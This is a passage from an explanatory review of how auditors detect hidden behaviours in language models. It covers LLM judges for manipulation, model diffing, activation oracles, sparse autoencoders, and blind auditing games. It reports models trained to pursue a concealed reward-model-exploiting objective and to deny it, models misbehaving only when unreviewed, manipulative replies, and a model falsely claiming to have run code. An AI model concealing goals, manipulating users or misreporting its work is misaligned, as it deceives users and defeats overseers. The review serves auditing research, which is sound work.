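Most of these are old techniques of human persuasion. To check that they occur in publicly available models, Srivastav and colleagues tested each kind with five prompts on three models, and every model produced at least one example. For instance, when a user wrote to Grok 3 about ordering a family-size pizza while overweight, the reply mocked the user for "drowning in grease and self-indulgence".

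To get reliably labelled replies for the main experiment, they built workflows around two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The workflows produced a given kind of manipulation when a prompt touched on a chosen topic and an ordinary reply otherwise. They generated 400 replies for each kind, or 4,000 in total, half of them manipulative. People checked the labels on a tenth of the data. They meant the manipulation to be easy to spot, so each manipulative reply displayed it openly in a single turn.

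A judge saw a prompt and a reply, and answered whether manipulation was present. In one condition, the judge received a description of the right kind of manipulation, and in another, only a general instruction to look for manipulation. Three judges also took the test with all ten definitions at once. The table gives the average error rates for those three and for Claude Opus 4. Misses are a share of the manipulative replies, and false alarms are a share of the ordinary ones.

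| Judge | Error | Right category given | All ten given | No category given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Misses | 12% | 9% | 20% |
| | False alarms | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Misses | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| | False alarms | 11% | 21% | 10% |
| o3 | Misses | 22% | 33% | 52% |
| | False alarms | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Misses | 7% | not tested | 2% |
| | False alarms | 15% | not tested | 66% |

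Without a category, the three OpenAI models missed more manipulation than they did with one, and o3 missed over half of it. Claude Opus 4's misses fell to almost none, but it also flagged two thirds of the ordinary replies. Of the 11 judges that Srivastav and colleagues tested in both conditions, misses rose for five, fell for five and stayed the same for one.

All 11 judges became worse at telling manipulative replies from ordinary ones. The average of the two error rates rose for every judge, from 11% to 34% for Claude Opus 4 and from 16% to about 28% for o3. A judge without a definition has to choose how much evidence is enough. It seems that o3 required a lot and Claude Opus 4 required little, so the same lack of information produced opposite errors.

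Some of the false alarms may have been correct. A reply written to contain no emotional manipulation could still be evasive, and flagging it for vagueness would have counted as an error. Srivastav and colleagues accept this but point out that it can't explain the misses, because those replies definitely contained manipulation. They also read the written reasoning of one judge, Qwen's QwQ-32B, and found that this reasoning often led it to treat manipulative replies as harmless.

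The condition with all ten definitions most resembles an audit with a complete list. It helped o3 considerably, although o3 still missed a third of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 missed slightly less than it did with only the right definition, but its false alarms nearly tripled. A complete list is therefore less useful than knowing which item to look for, and lengthening a list can increase false alarms.

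But auditors rarely have a complete list. An experiment closer to their situation would give a judge definitions of nine kinds of manipulation and test it on a tenth. The judge might do even worse than with no definitions if the nine drew its attention away from the tenth, as Petri's preset scenarios seem to have drawn attention away from animal welfare in AuditBench.

The experiment may also understate how hard it is to find truly unfamiliar dangers. The judges without a category were still looking for manipulation, and their training data presumably covered all ten kinds, so they lacked only a reminder. Anthropic has released several more capable models since Claude Opus 4, and newer judges might do better. But improvement isn't certain, because without a category GPT-5.4 missed more than GPT-4.1, though it raised fewer false alarms.

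### How false alarms turn into misses

Claude Opus 4's results might look acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But somebody has to check the alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and Bayes' rule gives it as

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where π is the share of replies that are manipulative, TPR is the share of manipulative replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of ordinary replies that it flags.

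Half the replies in the experiment were manipulative, which makes precision higher than it would be in practice. When GPT-4.1 checked specifically for excessive caution, it caught 99% of cases with a precision of 82%. Those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 22%. At the same rates, if only 5% of replies showed excessive caution, precision would be about 19%, so about four out of five alarms would be wrong.

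Suppose that auditors have 10,000 replies, of which 100 are manipulative, and enough time to check 200 alarms. Without a category, Claude Opus 4 would flag 98 of the manipulative replies, along with about 6,530 ordinary ones. If the auditors pick 200 of these alarms at random, they will find about 3 manipulative replies on average and miss about 97, even though Claude Opus 4 failed to flag only 2.

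With o3 as the judge, there would be only 48 correct alarms, but about 300 false ones, so the same 200 checks would find about 28 manipulative replies. That is roughly nine times as many as with Claude Opus 4, even though o3 missed half the manipulation. If the auditors had time to check every alarm, Claude Opus 4 would be far better.

How much a category helps also depends on how many flagged replies people can check. GPT-4.1 would lead the auditors to about 16 manipulative replies with the right category and 8 without it. But o3 would lead them to about 15 with the category and 28 without it, because the category makes it flag more ordinary replies. These calculations apply each judge's average error rates to an invented set of replies, so the general pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

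In practice, auditors would start with the alarms that look most serious rather than pick at random, as Anthropic did when it had people read the most concerning groups of transcripts. This helps a lot with known dangers but less with unfamiliar ones, because a danger has to look serious to rank near the top. A danger that nobody has thought to worry about will probably rank near the bottom, among thousands of false alarms.

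### From replies to features

The judges in this experiment read finished replies, not features, so their error rates can't be applied to an interpretability audit. Auditors who read features probably also do worse without a category, but the size of the effect is unknown. It could be larger, because a feature label of a few words contains much less information than a whole reply. It could also be smaller, because a label sometimes names the danger outright, as it did for the model that opposed AI regulation.

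False alarms are probably at least as big a problem. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features contains 10 dangerous ones, and a language model reads every label and flags 90% of the dangerous features and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous features and about 820 harmless ones. An auditor with time to investigate 50 of the flagged features, chosen at random, would find about 0.5 dangerous ones on average.

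Srivastav and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise each of the ten kinds of manipulation from a numerical summary of the text. For several kinds, the classifiers' F1 scores fell below 0.15 when the same manipulation appeared in a context they hadn't seen in training. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that used similar words. Activations may contain better information than a summary of the text, but a probe could fail in the same way if its training examples are too narrow. An auditor could then list the right danger, have a probe for it, and still miss it in a new setting.

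Human experts can also overlook things they are not searching for. Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans each for nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who took the same test noticed it, so expertise gave some protection, but not much. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology, some of which used medically important surprises, such as a large breast mass. The comparison with audits is loose. *Eye Movements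 in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect problems outside the main purpose of a scan and may have search strategies for them, but those strategies would not cover a gorilla. A gorilla is also a familiar thing in an unexpected place, so the experiment resembles missing a danger that is on nobody's list rather than missing a concept that has no word. Language models also now do much of the reading in audits, and their lapses of attention may be quite different from ours.

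Auditors can search both with and without a list of dangers, but the order probably matters. A list could anchor a whole audit, as labels seemed to anchor one of the DECODE experts. It would be safer for some auditors to do an open search before they see the list, or for a separate team to do it. Auditors could also reserve some checks for items that no list selected. With time for 200 checks, for example, they might use 150 on the highest-ranked alarms and 50 on a random sample of everything else. They would find fewer known dangers, and most of the 50 items would be harmless, but only those 50 checks could find a danger that the ranking scored low.

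## Looking for what does not fit: comparing models and reading the remainder

Auditors can also compare a model with other models and examine whatever doesn't match, which researchers call model diffing. They need another model to compare with, but they don't need to know in advance what danger looks like. The investigators who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o compared versions of those models, but they already knew roughly what to look for from the models' visible behaviour. When there is no such behaviour to guide them, auditors have to rely on the comparison to suggest what the danger is. Some methods can do this, while others show only that two models differ.

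### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models. Each had learned one narrow thing, such as false facts about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice.

They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activation hⱼ from the fine-tuned model's activation h′ⱼ, and averaged over the passages:

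δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

To translate δⱼ into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name a related word. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests.

For a model with false beliefs about baking, the words from the comparison included "Culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a heading about a cake-baking method. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the comparison revealed a trait that a person reading the training data would have missed.

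An investigator agent that had these results and could put five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Neither agent had a list of possible subjects, so in this setting the method helped identify the difference as well as detect it.

But averaging favours traits that are always present. As with turn-averaged dictionaries, a rare signal barely affects the average, so a behaviour with a rare trigger can disappear from δⱼ, however strong it is when triggered.

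The traces also seem to be a side effect of repetitive training data. If every example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the δⱼ component of the fine-tuned models' activations with the same component from the original models. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

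When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Companies train their models on varied data, so an auditor of a real model should expect much fainter clues than in these experiments. The method may still help with a narrow, late stage of training. The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, even though that comparison also included everything the chat training had changed.

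### Comparing what two models write

Auditors without access to activations can compare only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the answers, and features that activate more often on one model's answers become the candidate differences. These features describe the text of the answers, not the internals of the models being compared.

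The two methods did about equally well on new prompts, although the sparse autoencoder tended to pick out details of wording. For a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model detected an increase in tables, and the sparse autoencoder detected an increase in the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables and found them in 13.9% of the new version's answers, up from 0.7%. This change was previously undocumented, which shows that a method with no list can discover something unexpected.

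An auditor may still overlook the dangerous item among the discoveries. One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. The language-model method reported that it gave harmful advice and also that its replies were shorter. Kempf and colleagues measured each difference by its frequency f, the share of test prompts on which it is visible, and its accuracy a, the share of those cases in which it points to the right model. Earlier work had combined the two in a score equivalent to

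f(2a − 1)

Harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, for a score of 0.034. Shorter replies had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a score of about 0.73. Ranking by this score would place shorter replies far above harmful advice, which is a good reason to report frequency and accuracy separately, as Kempf and colleagues do. They also had three language models rate how interesting each difference was on a scale of 1 to 5. Harmful advice rated only one point higher than shorter replies, at 2.67 to 1.67.

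Both methods missed one model's hidden assumption that its users were women. They instead reported shorter answers and occasional garbled text, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Comparing those answers could not have revealed it, though the researchers think access to the model's internals might have. They also point out that their measures apply only to the differences a method reports, so a method can score highly even if it misses many others.

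Comparing a model with a nearly identical safe one doesn't guarantee success either. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of models, hiding a harmful behaviour in only one of each pair, and another team tried to identify the compromised model. For language models, the effective methods required some hints about the behaviour, even though the auditors knew that one of the two models was compromised.

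### What a panel of reference models can't explain

Comparing a model with its earlier version reveals only what has changed, so it misses any dangerous trait the earlier version already had. Auditors could instead compare the model with several models from other developers. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) do this by training one dictionary on a panel of reference models and a second on the part of a new model's activations that the first can't explain.

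They call the first dictionary an atlas. All the reference models read the same text, and a single encoder E turns their activations h₁ to hₖ into one list of feature strengths. Each model i has its own decoder Dᵢ, which rebuilds its activation from the shared list:

z = E(h₁, …, hₖ)

ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

Training minimises the total share of variation that the atlas leaves unexplained, where h̄ᵢ is model i's average activation:

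Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Dᵢz‖² / ‖hᵢ − h̄ᵢ‖²

Dividing by the variation in each model's activations prevents the models with the largest activations from dominating.

To audit a new model, the auditor keeps the encoder fixed and fits only a new decoder D∗, which predicts the new model's activation h∗ from z. The reference models still supply z by reading the same text. Whatever D∗ can't predict is the remainder:

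r = h∗ − D∗z

The auditor then trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on r. Suppose the new model's activation is (4, 1, 2) and the atlas predicts (4, 1, 0). The remainder r is (0, 0, 2), which is about 19% of the activation's squared length. An autoencoder trained on the whole activation would use some of its features on the first two entries. The one trained on r only has to learn the third, so an unusual concept no longer competes with all the common ones for features.

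Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, so that each omitted model could serve as the new model. Then they planted three objectives, one at a time, in Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the second dictionary by how much more active they were on transcripts that displayed the objective than on controls.

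In both models, the top-ranked feature matched the planted objective every time. Wu and Che also tested two other methods on Mistral. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the best matching feature had an average rank of 12. With a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models so that features used by only one of them stand out, the best match had an average rank of 9.

This experiment is a weaker test of discovery than the ranks make it look, because the ranking required transcripts that already displayed the planted objective. Anyone with those transcripts could have noticed the mousse by reading them. The experiment shows that the remainder cleanly isolates a behaviour once an auditor can trigger it, but it does not show that an auditor would find a behaviour nobody had triggered.

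The comparison with the rival methods may also be uneven. For Lunaria Mousse on Mistral, 59% of the tokens used to train the second dictionary came from transcripts that displayed the objective. The rival dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens. If most of those were ordinary text, the planted concept was far rarer in their training data, and dictionaries tend not to learn features for rare concepts. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same few hundred transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from subtracting the atlas's predictions.

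A remainder from a real audit would also contain much more than a hidden objective. By Wu and Che's main measure, the atlas left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. Much of this is probably harmless structure that the atlas didn't learn or that a linear decoder couldn't predict. The second dictionary for Qwen, trained on ordinary text, had 6,723 working features, none of them labelled, so the auditor would again have to decide which features to read.

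An unplanned finding about Qwen comes closer to discovering an unlisted concept. Wu and Che compared the remainder on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones. The features that stood out concerned emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave less weight to individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced the share of Qwen's answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% on one set of test prompts, and had almost no effect on answers about subjects such as mathematics and cooking. The researchers had chosen politics as the subject but hadn't specified this framing, so the method identified a specific way in which Qwen was different.

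### When every reference model has the same fault

Wu and Che acknowledge that a trait shared by all the reference models will look normal. Suppose every reference model flatters its users, perhaps because they were all trained on human approval. The atlas will probably have features for flattery, D∗ will use them to predict the new model's flattery, and the remainder will contain almost none of it. The auditor could still find flattery by reading the atlas itself but, as with any other dictionary, would have to choose the right features and recognise the danger.

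The atlas rebuilds every model on the panel, so it may include a feature for a trait that only one of them has, if the trait appears often enough. If each of four reference models independently has a 20% chance of having a certain fault, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them has it. A larger panel explains more of a new model's harmless activity, but it is also more likely to include a model with the same fault as the new one, and so to explain that fault away. The atlas does record how strongly each model uses each feature, which could expose a fault that the new model shares with only one reference model.

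The Qwen finding also depends on the panel of reference models. Wu and Che say that models with training more similar to Qwen's might have absorbed the political framing into the atlas, removing it from the remainder. A harmless regional habit would also stand out if no reference model shared it, so a feature found outside the panel deserves a closer look but is not necessarily dangerous.

Auditors can do without reference models by comparing a model's answers with one another. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from one model to each of 300 ambiguous questions, then grouped the answers both by meaning and by which internal features had contributed to them. Two answers can mean much the same thing but rely on different features, and comparing their text would miss this. In principle, the method could reveal that a model sometimes gives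 a safe answer for an unusual reason. However, the auditor has to choose the question, and Cho and colleagues studied ambiguity rather than danger.

### Describing activations in words

Most of these methods produce a direction or a feature, which the auditor must still interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the point the activations came from.

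The auditor runs the suspect model on some text, collects an activation v, and gives the oracle a question with a placeholder token in it. After the oracle's second layer, a program changes the oracle's own activation g at the placeholder to

g + ‖g‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length gives the oracle the direction of v but not its strength. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) both become (0.6, 0.8) before the multiplication by ‖g‖. This lets the oracle handle activations from many sources. But when v is the difference between two models, a large difference and a tiny, possibly meaningless one in the same direction give the oracle the same input.

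Oracles can recover information that is never stated in a model's output. One test used models with a hidden assumption about the user's gender, the kind of model on which both methods based on written answers had failed. The oracle's answers usually identified the assumption. But Karvonen and colleagues knew what was hidden and asked about it directly, which is in effect checking a list with one item on it. An auditor who didn't suspect an assumption about gender would have had no reason to ask.

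They also gave an oracle the differences between original models and versions trained on bad advice, and asked it the open question of what was happening in the text. An agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with the technique of Minder and colleagues. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the subject, such as risky finance, while a higher score required recognising that something was wrong with the model. A higher score may have been impossible, because most of these models behaved well outside their narrow subject. But an auditor who learned only that a model had been trained on finance could easily have considered it harmless.

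An oracle usually gives an answer even when it is guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) identifies two further problems. Oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and they may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that alone. The auditor then learns only what they could have learned by reading the text.

Oracles can also falsely reassure auditors. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle tended to answer "no" regardless and was right only half the time. An auditor who read only its written answers would have missed most of the sycophancy. The oracle's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" were much more informative, and ranked a random sycophantic case above a random honest one 83% of the time.

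Bauer and colleagues improved the training, mainly with better questions about the model's own reasoning. The new oracles were less vague and did better overall, but still often made things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. In a test with secret words, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but kept only 19% of the cases, which implies that it also discarded roughly three in five of the correct answers. This could be a particular problem for a concept that has no word, since the oracle might describe it differently each time and the filter would then reject the answers even if they were all reasonable.

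The natural language autoencoder, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the tool that helped explain the unexpected Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6, describes an activation without being given a question. One language model turns the activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They are trained together, with a reward for accurate rebuilding, so the description should mention whatever contributes most to the activation, including things nobody asked about. But omitting a faint component barely affects the rebuilding. If a concept has strength 0.5 in an activation of length 10, and is perpendicular to everything else in it, leaving it out loses only 0.25% of the squared length. The description is also made of words, so it can express an unnamed concept only by combining familiar ones.

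### Testing how easily a model learns a bad habit

A model may behave badly only in circumstances that the auditor never thinks to create. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for such behaviour by measuring how readily a model learns it. They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples while updating only a small, random fraction p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to start displaying it openly. Their measure is

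R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the behaviour appears after training the fraction p, and e(1) is how strongly it appears after training all the weights.

Kane and colleagues studied five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then trained both groups on examples of bad behaviour that didn't mention the lack of review. When they trained only 5% of the weights, each of the five models learned to display its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did.

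The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't, but the researchers' test prompts showed no sign of this. After training with 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in this model.

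With limited-parameter fine-tuning, auditors therefore don't have to guess the trigger, but they still have to guess the behaviour, because someone must supply examples of it. The method also doesn't use activations, so it can't point auditors to a concept they hadn't considered. At most, it can indicate that a model is unusually ready to behave in a way somebody has already described.

This limit is less severe because the examples don't have to match exactly. An AuditBench model that opposed AI regulation learned faster than its original from examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and argued for rapid deployment. A varied collection of bad examples might therefore catch some unlisted dangers, if they were similar enough to listed ones. On a model with 8 billion parameters, one training run took 14 to 89 minutes on a single high-end chip. Testing 1,000 candidate behaviours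 once each would take about 230 to 1,500 hours of chip time, which is a lot but not prohibitive.

Choosing the fraction p is harder. The comparison can't tell models apart if p is so small that none of them learns anything, or so large that they all learn everything. The useful range was 3% to 10% for most of the planted behaviours, but 15% to 25% for a tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress. When Kane and colleagues compared the five planted behaviours with one another at 5%, they failed to pick out the model that left tasks unfinished, because none of the models learned that habit easily. An auditor who didn't know the right range could have cleared that model. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

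### Are sparse autoencoders best at finding the unknown?

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several large tests. Across 113 tasks of detecting a concept in text, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player, they added nothing to simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. In another test, which covered 500 concepts, plain prompting was better than sparse autoencoders at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that these tests don't measure the strength of sparse autoencoders, which is listing concepts nobody specified. In each test, people specified the concept in advance.

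In one successful example, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and labelled those features. This produced better hypotheses about what attracts readers than rival methods did. In another example, researchers found a "rabbit" feature active in a language model before it had begun the line of verse that would end with "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and experiments confirmed it.

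Peng and colleagues argue that flawed features do less harm in discovery than in detection, because researchers can test each hypothesis and reject the bad ones. Testing deals well with false alarms but not with misses, since researchers can't test a hypothesis if no feature in the dictionary points them to it. In both examples, the researchers also had a target for selecting features, either the number of readers or a particular line of verse, but an auditor with no symptom to investigate has no such target.

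The comparison by Kempf and colleagues also weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders have a special advantage in discovery. Finding undocumented differences between models is the kind of task at which Peng and colleagues expect them to excel, yet a language model that only read the answers did about as well. However, the sparse autoencoder in this comparison described text through a separate reader model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary trained on the suspect model's own activations could reveal something the model never writes.

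Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind ran some of the negative tests, debated their meaning online with Sam Marks of Anthropic. Nanda recalls that the original hopes were to find unknown unknowns, represent concepts crisply and ideally break a model's activity down completely. His team tested the last two. He considers finding unknown unknowns still promising, but "a weaker claim alone". He also sees the results as evidence against the dictionaries. If an ordinary probe detects harmful intent much better than a classifier built on a few dictionary features, either harmful intent isn't a real concept inside the model or the dictionary has failed to capture it.

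Marks disagrees, arguing that these tests measured whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if a sparse autoencoder divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argues, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not work better on new kinds of text. If he is right, the poor results are weak evidence about whether a dictionary is complete. They don't show that it is complete either, and the evidence about missing and absorbed concepts doesn't come from these tests.

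Marks and Nanda also seem to differ about how much unknown dangers matter to the case for interpretability. Marks attributes only about 35% of the field's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear will give the same answer whenever people want to hear what the model believes. Nanda thinks most of the impressive uses of sparse autoencoders so far have been in discovery, and he leans towards making discovery a central focus of the field, though he sees good arguments on both sides.

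One of Nanda's colleagues added that sparse autoencoders may be useful for suggesting hypotheses but no better at it than methods that take fewer resources and need no access to a model's internals. Settling this would require a model with a behaviour that its ordinary answers don't reveal, and auditors who receive different tools but no hint about what to look for.

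## What blind auditing games show about how often auditors miss

In a blind auditing game, a red team prepares one or more models, usually with a planted behaviour, and a blue team investigates them without being told what the behaviour is. Researchers have run these games with human auditors, language-model agents, and both working together. The auditors found everything in some games and nothing in others. The reasons for this spread matter more than the average success rate, because only some of them involve unfamiliar concepts.

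### One motive behind dozens of habits

In 2025, four human teams investigated a language model that Anthropic researchers had given a hidden objective. The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human raters to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can exploit these mistakes to earn high scores without giving better answers.

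According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, the model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were innocuous, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. Anthropic mentions that the model's responses also included requests for tips. To win, a team had to find the single motive behind all these habits.

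Three of the four teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The observed miss rate was therefore 25%, but with so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also audited the same model, so we can't tell from these results how they would have done with a different danger.

This danger was fairly familiar, because exploiting a reward model's mistakes is a form of reward hacking, which AI safety researchers already worried about. The training data also described it in plain English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier versions of the game depended crucially on access to that data.

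The training data mattered for features too. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, auditing agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented study. Their own version of the game used a dictionary trained on generic text. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, so an auditor who relied on it might have reported only a habit that seemed harmless.

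Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a model similar to the game's from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public dictionary. Among the 20 most active features at the start of the model's answers, one activated whenever the model exploited a supposed preference, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. In the original Llama model, the same feature activates mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so a label based on that model could have been unhelpful to auditors. The researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

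### Agents that settle on an answer too early

Researchers can run a language-model agent afresh on the same auditing game as many times as they like, whereas people can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic built an investigator agent that could chat with the audited model, use interpretability tools and search the training data, and ran it on the hidden-objective game. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

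The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic's remedy was to run many copies in parallel and have another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This is a large improvement, but less than one might expect from pooling. If the runs were independent and the second agent recognised every correct answer, four runs would have been enough:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43

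Ten independent runs would have reached 75%. The actual result was lower either because the copies tended to fail at the same points or because the second agent lost correct findings when it combined them. Either explanation would be a reason to doubt that more auditors of the same kind will find what one auditor misses.

Even these figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game. But the agent had some weaknesses that people don't share, such as losing track of its work during a long investigation.

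Another agent in the same project had the easier job of building a test for a behaviour that researchers had described to it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The tasks and models were different, so the gap between 88% and 13% doesn't measure the value of knowing what to look for, but it fits the general pattern that checking for a described danger is much easier than discovering one. A third agent, which searched broadly for anything concerning, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review the many transcripts it produced.

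When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the hidden-objective game in 2026, they gave some agents a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into prose. These agents could succeed without access to the training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. They still missed the hidden objective in at least 85% of runs.

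The tool's translations also depended on which layer it read. Translations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study. Those from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the motive.

The rerun also showed how a wrong expectation can lead auditors away from evidence. Some agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented study, while others could search all the training data. The agents with more data did worse, even though they had a word for the danger and access to the evidence. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there. The agents with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

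### What AuditBench adds

These results all come from one hidden objective, whereas AuditBench has 14 behaviours, each trained into four versions of the same model. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour (documents describing it or example conversations) with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools. They ran their investigator agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set, which made 896 runs per set. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and in 12 of the sets it also had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

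| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a second model setting the scene | 53.2% |
| Answers with fixed opening words, which a second model writes | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations generated by Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

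The best tool therefore still missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. It didn't use the model's internals, and neither did the next two.

How the model was trained mattered about as much as which tool the agents used. Averaged over tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned it from documents. They found it in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from examples and had the more effective training against admitting it. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

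Tools that read or change the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest group, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group as a whole, but they did help with some behaviours. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two tools that don't use internals.

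That example may make the tool look more effective than it is. Opposition to AI regulation was one of the six behaviours, out of 14, that Sheshadri and colleagues set aside for developing their tools. They chose the cut-off for discarding incoherent groups of features partly by how well the remaining features pointed to behaviours like this one. An auditor of a new model would have to set the cut-off without knowing which features were important.

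The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger agent would probably miss less. But the results don't suggest that the agent's ability was the only problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers from AuditBench models and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour, if there was one, without a list of candidates. When the prompt had asked the models directly about hidden behaviour, Sonnet identified at least the topic in 38% of draws.

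Prasanna and colleagues then trained new models to imitate the AuditBench ones. The new models learned the behaviours but were more likely to disclose them, and the auditor's success rate rose to 78%. The auditor had no list in either case, so the difference came from how explicit the evidence was. Many of the original misses therefore probably had little to do with whether the auditor had the right concept.

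### Evidence that agents saw and misread

Other misses in AuditBench occurred after a tool had produced good evidence. Two kinds are especially relevant to unfamiliar dangers, although Sheshadri and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

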